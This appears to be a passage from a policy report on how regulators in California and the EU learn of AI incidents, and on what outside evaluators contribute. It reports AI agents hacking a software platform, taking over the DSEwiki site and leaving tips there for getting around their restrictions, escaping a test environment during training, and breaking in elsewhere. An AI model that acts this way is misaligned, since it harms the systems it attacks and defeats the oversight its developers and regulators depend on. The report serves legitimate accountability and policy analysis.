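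The state and OpenAI disagree about how much the company then disclosed. According to The Vanguard, the state complains that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. If the state's account is right, an evaluator with its own records would be especially useful to investigators.

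Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the suit, when each side can demand the other's documents, could reveal more about what happened. A settlement before trial could prevent that. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation.

California may also change its reporting rules. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how companies could be made to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later he released the recommendations of a four-person expert panel. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists several that would affect evaluators:

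- a broader duty to report safety incidents, with 48 hours instead of 15 days for critical ones
- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees
- mandatory testing by licensed auditors, whom the state might assign instead of letting developers choose them
- a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

If legislators widen the definition of a critical safety incident, the public could probably report more through Cal OES too. Protection for contractors would help individual red teamers, but it wouldn't necessarily cover organisations such as METR. These are only proposals, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

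### The agents on a German website

A less famous incident is better evidence that publication can work. In early September, researchers published evidence that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language programming site that anyone can edit. The agents left about 18,000 messages there, including test answers and tips for getting around their restrictions, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*.

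The following Monday, a Commission spokesperson said that it had received an incident report and was looking into it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією* quotes him confirming that the report came from OpenAI. He apparently didn't say when it arrived. OpenAI may have reported the incident before the research came out, in which case the regulator already knew about it when the researchers informed the public. If OpenAI reported it afterwards, publication probably hastened the report or even caused it.

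Nobody was hurt and the site was small, so the takeover wasn't clearly a serious incident under the AI Act. OpenAI may have reported it because it reads the definition broadly, or to stay on good terms with the Commission. Either way, the Commission apparently received more than the law strictly guarantees.

Some incidents might have stayed secret if outsiders hadn't found them. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

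### The AI Office's requests and the panel's October meeting

At the end of July, the Commission hadn't decided whether to go beyond talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. One official told Reuters that it would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later, and in late August the AI Office began sending developers binding requests for information.

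The timing suggests that the July attacks prompted the requests, although the AI Office might have sent some anyway once it had the power. It already knew about the attacks from the developers, so it didn't need an outsider's tip. Evaluators could still have influenced what it asked. For example, by late August officials could read METR's findings and ask OpenAI about the agents' message board, but the public can't tell whether they did.

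The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission lists three subjects: incidents in which developers lost control of models, people's ability to monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build more capable successors. It doesn't name a particular event as the reason for the meeting, but several could have prompted it, including the takeover of DSEwiki and an OpenAI agent's escape from its test environment during training on 20 September. OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes, but according to California's complaint, the training run continued for another two hours.

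Panel members added questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is the clearest public sign that independent experts have affected the Office's investigations. They didn't need the 31 votes required for a qualified alert to add these questions, though there may also be a separate alert.

Several panel members have worked at evaluation organisations, but no public account of the meeting shows that an evaluator submitted evidence or that a member used a particular test result.

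### Do evaluators mostly inform regulators by publishing?

| Case | Where the public information came from | Who is known to have told a regulator | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A watchdog group, using the developer's documents | Nobody, though the group may have filed a complaint | California wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation |
| Hugging Face attack | The victim, then the developer and evaluators | OpenAI told the European Commission | Talks with the Commission; investigation and lawsuit in California |
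| Anthropic's three break-ins | The developer | Anthropic told the European Commission | Talks with the Commission |
| DSEwiki takeover | Published research | OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report | The Commission looked into it |

In these cases, outsiders' visible contributions all came through publication. Publishing reaches every regulator at once, doesn't require a finding to fit a legal definition, and makes it harder for a developer to stay silent.

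But publication is the only route that reliably leaves a public record. If companies have followed the Code of Practice and attached outside evaluators' reports to their own for every major model, the AI Office may already have received far more from evaluators privately than evaluators have published. METR can also report privately through its contract with the Commission. So the claim that evaluators mostly inform regulators by publishing is probably too strong for the EU.

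It is more plausible in California that regulators have received no concerns from outside evaluators, because developers there don't have to pass on evaluators' reports and the Cal OES portal excludes most dangerous test results. Even there, some evaluators may have written privately to the Attorney General.

Some evaluators may also keep quiet altogether. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reported. He was describing a general pressure and did not say that METR had withheld anything. Given this pressure, the lack of visible reports can't be attributed entirely to confidentiality.
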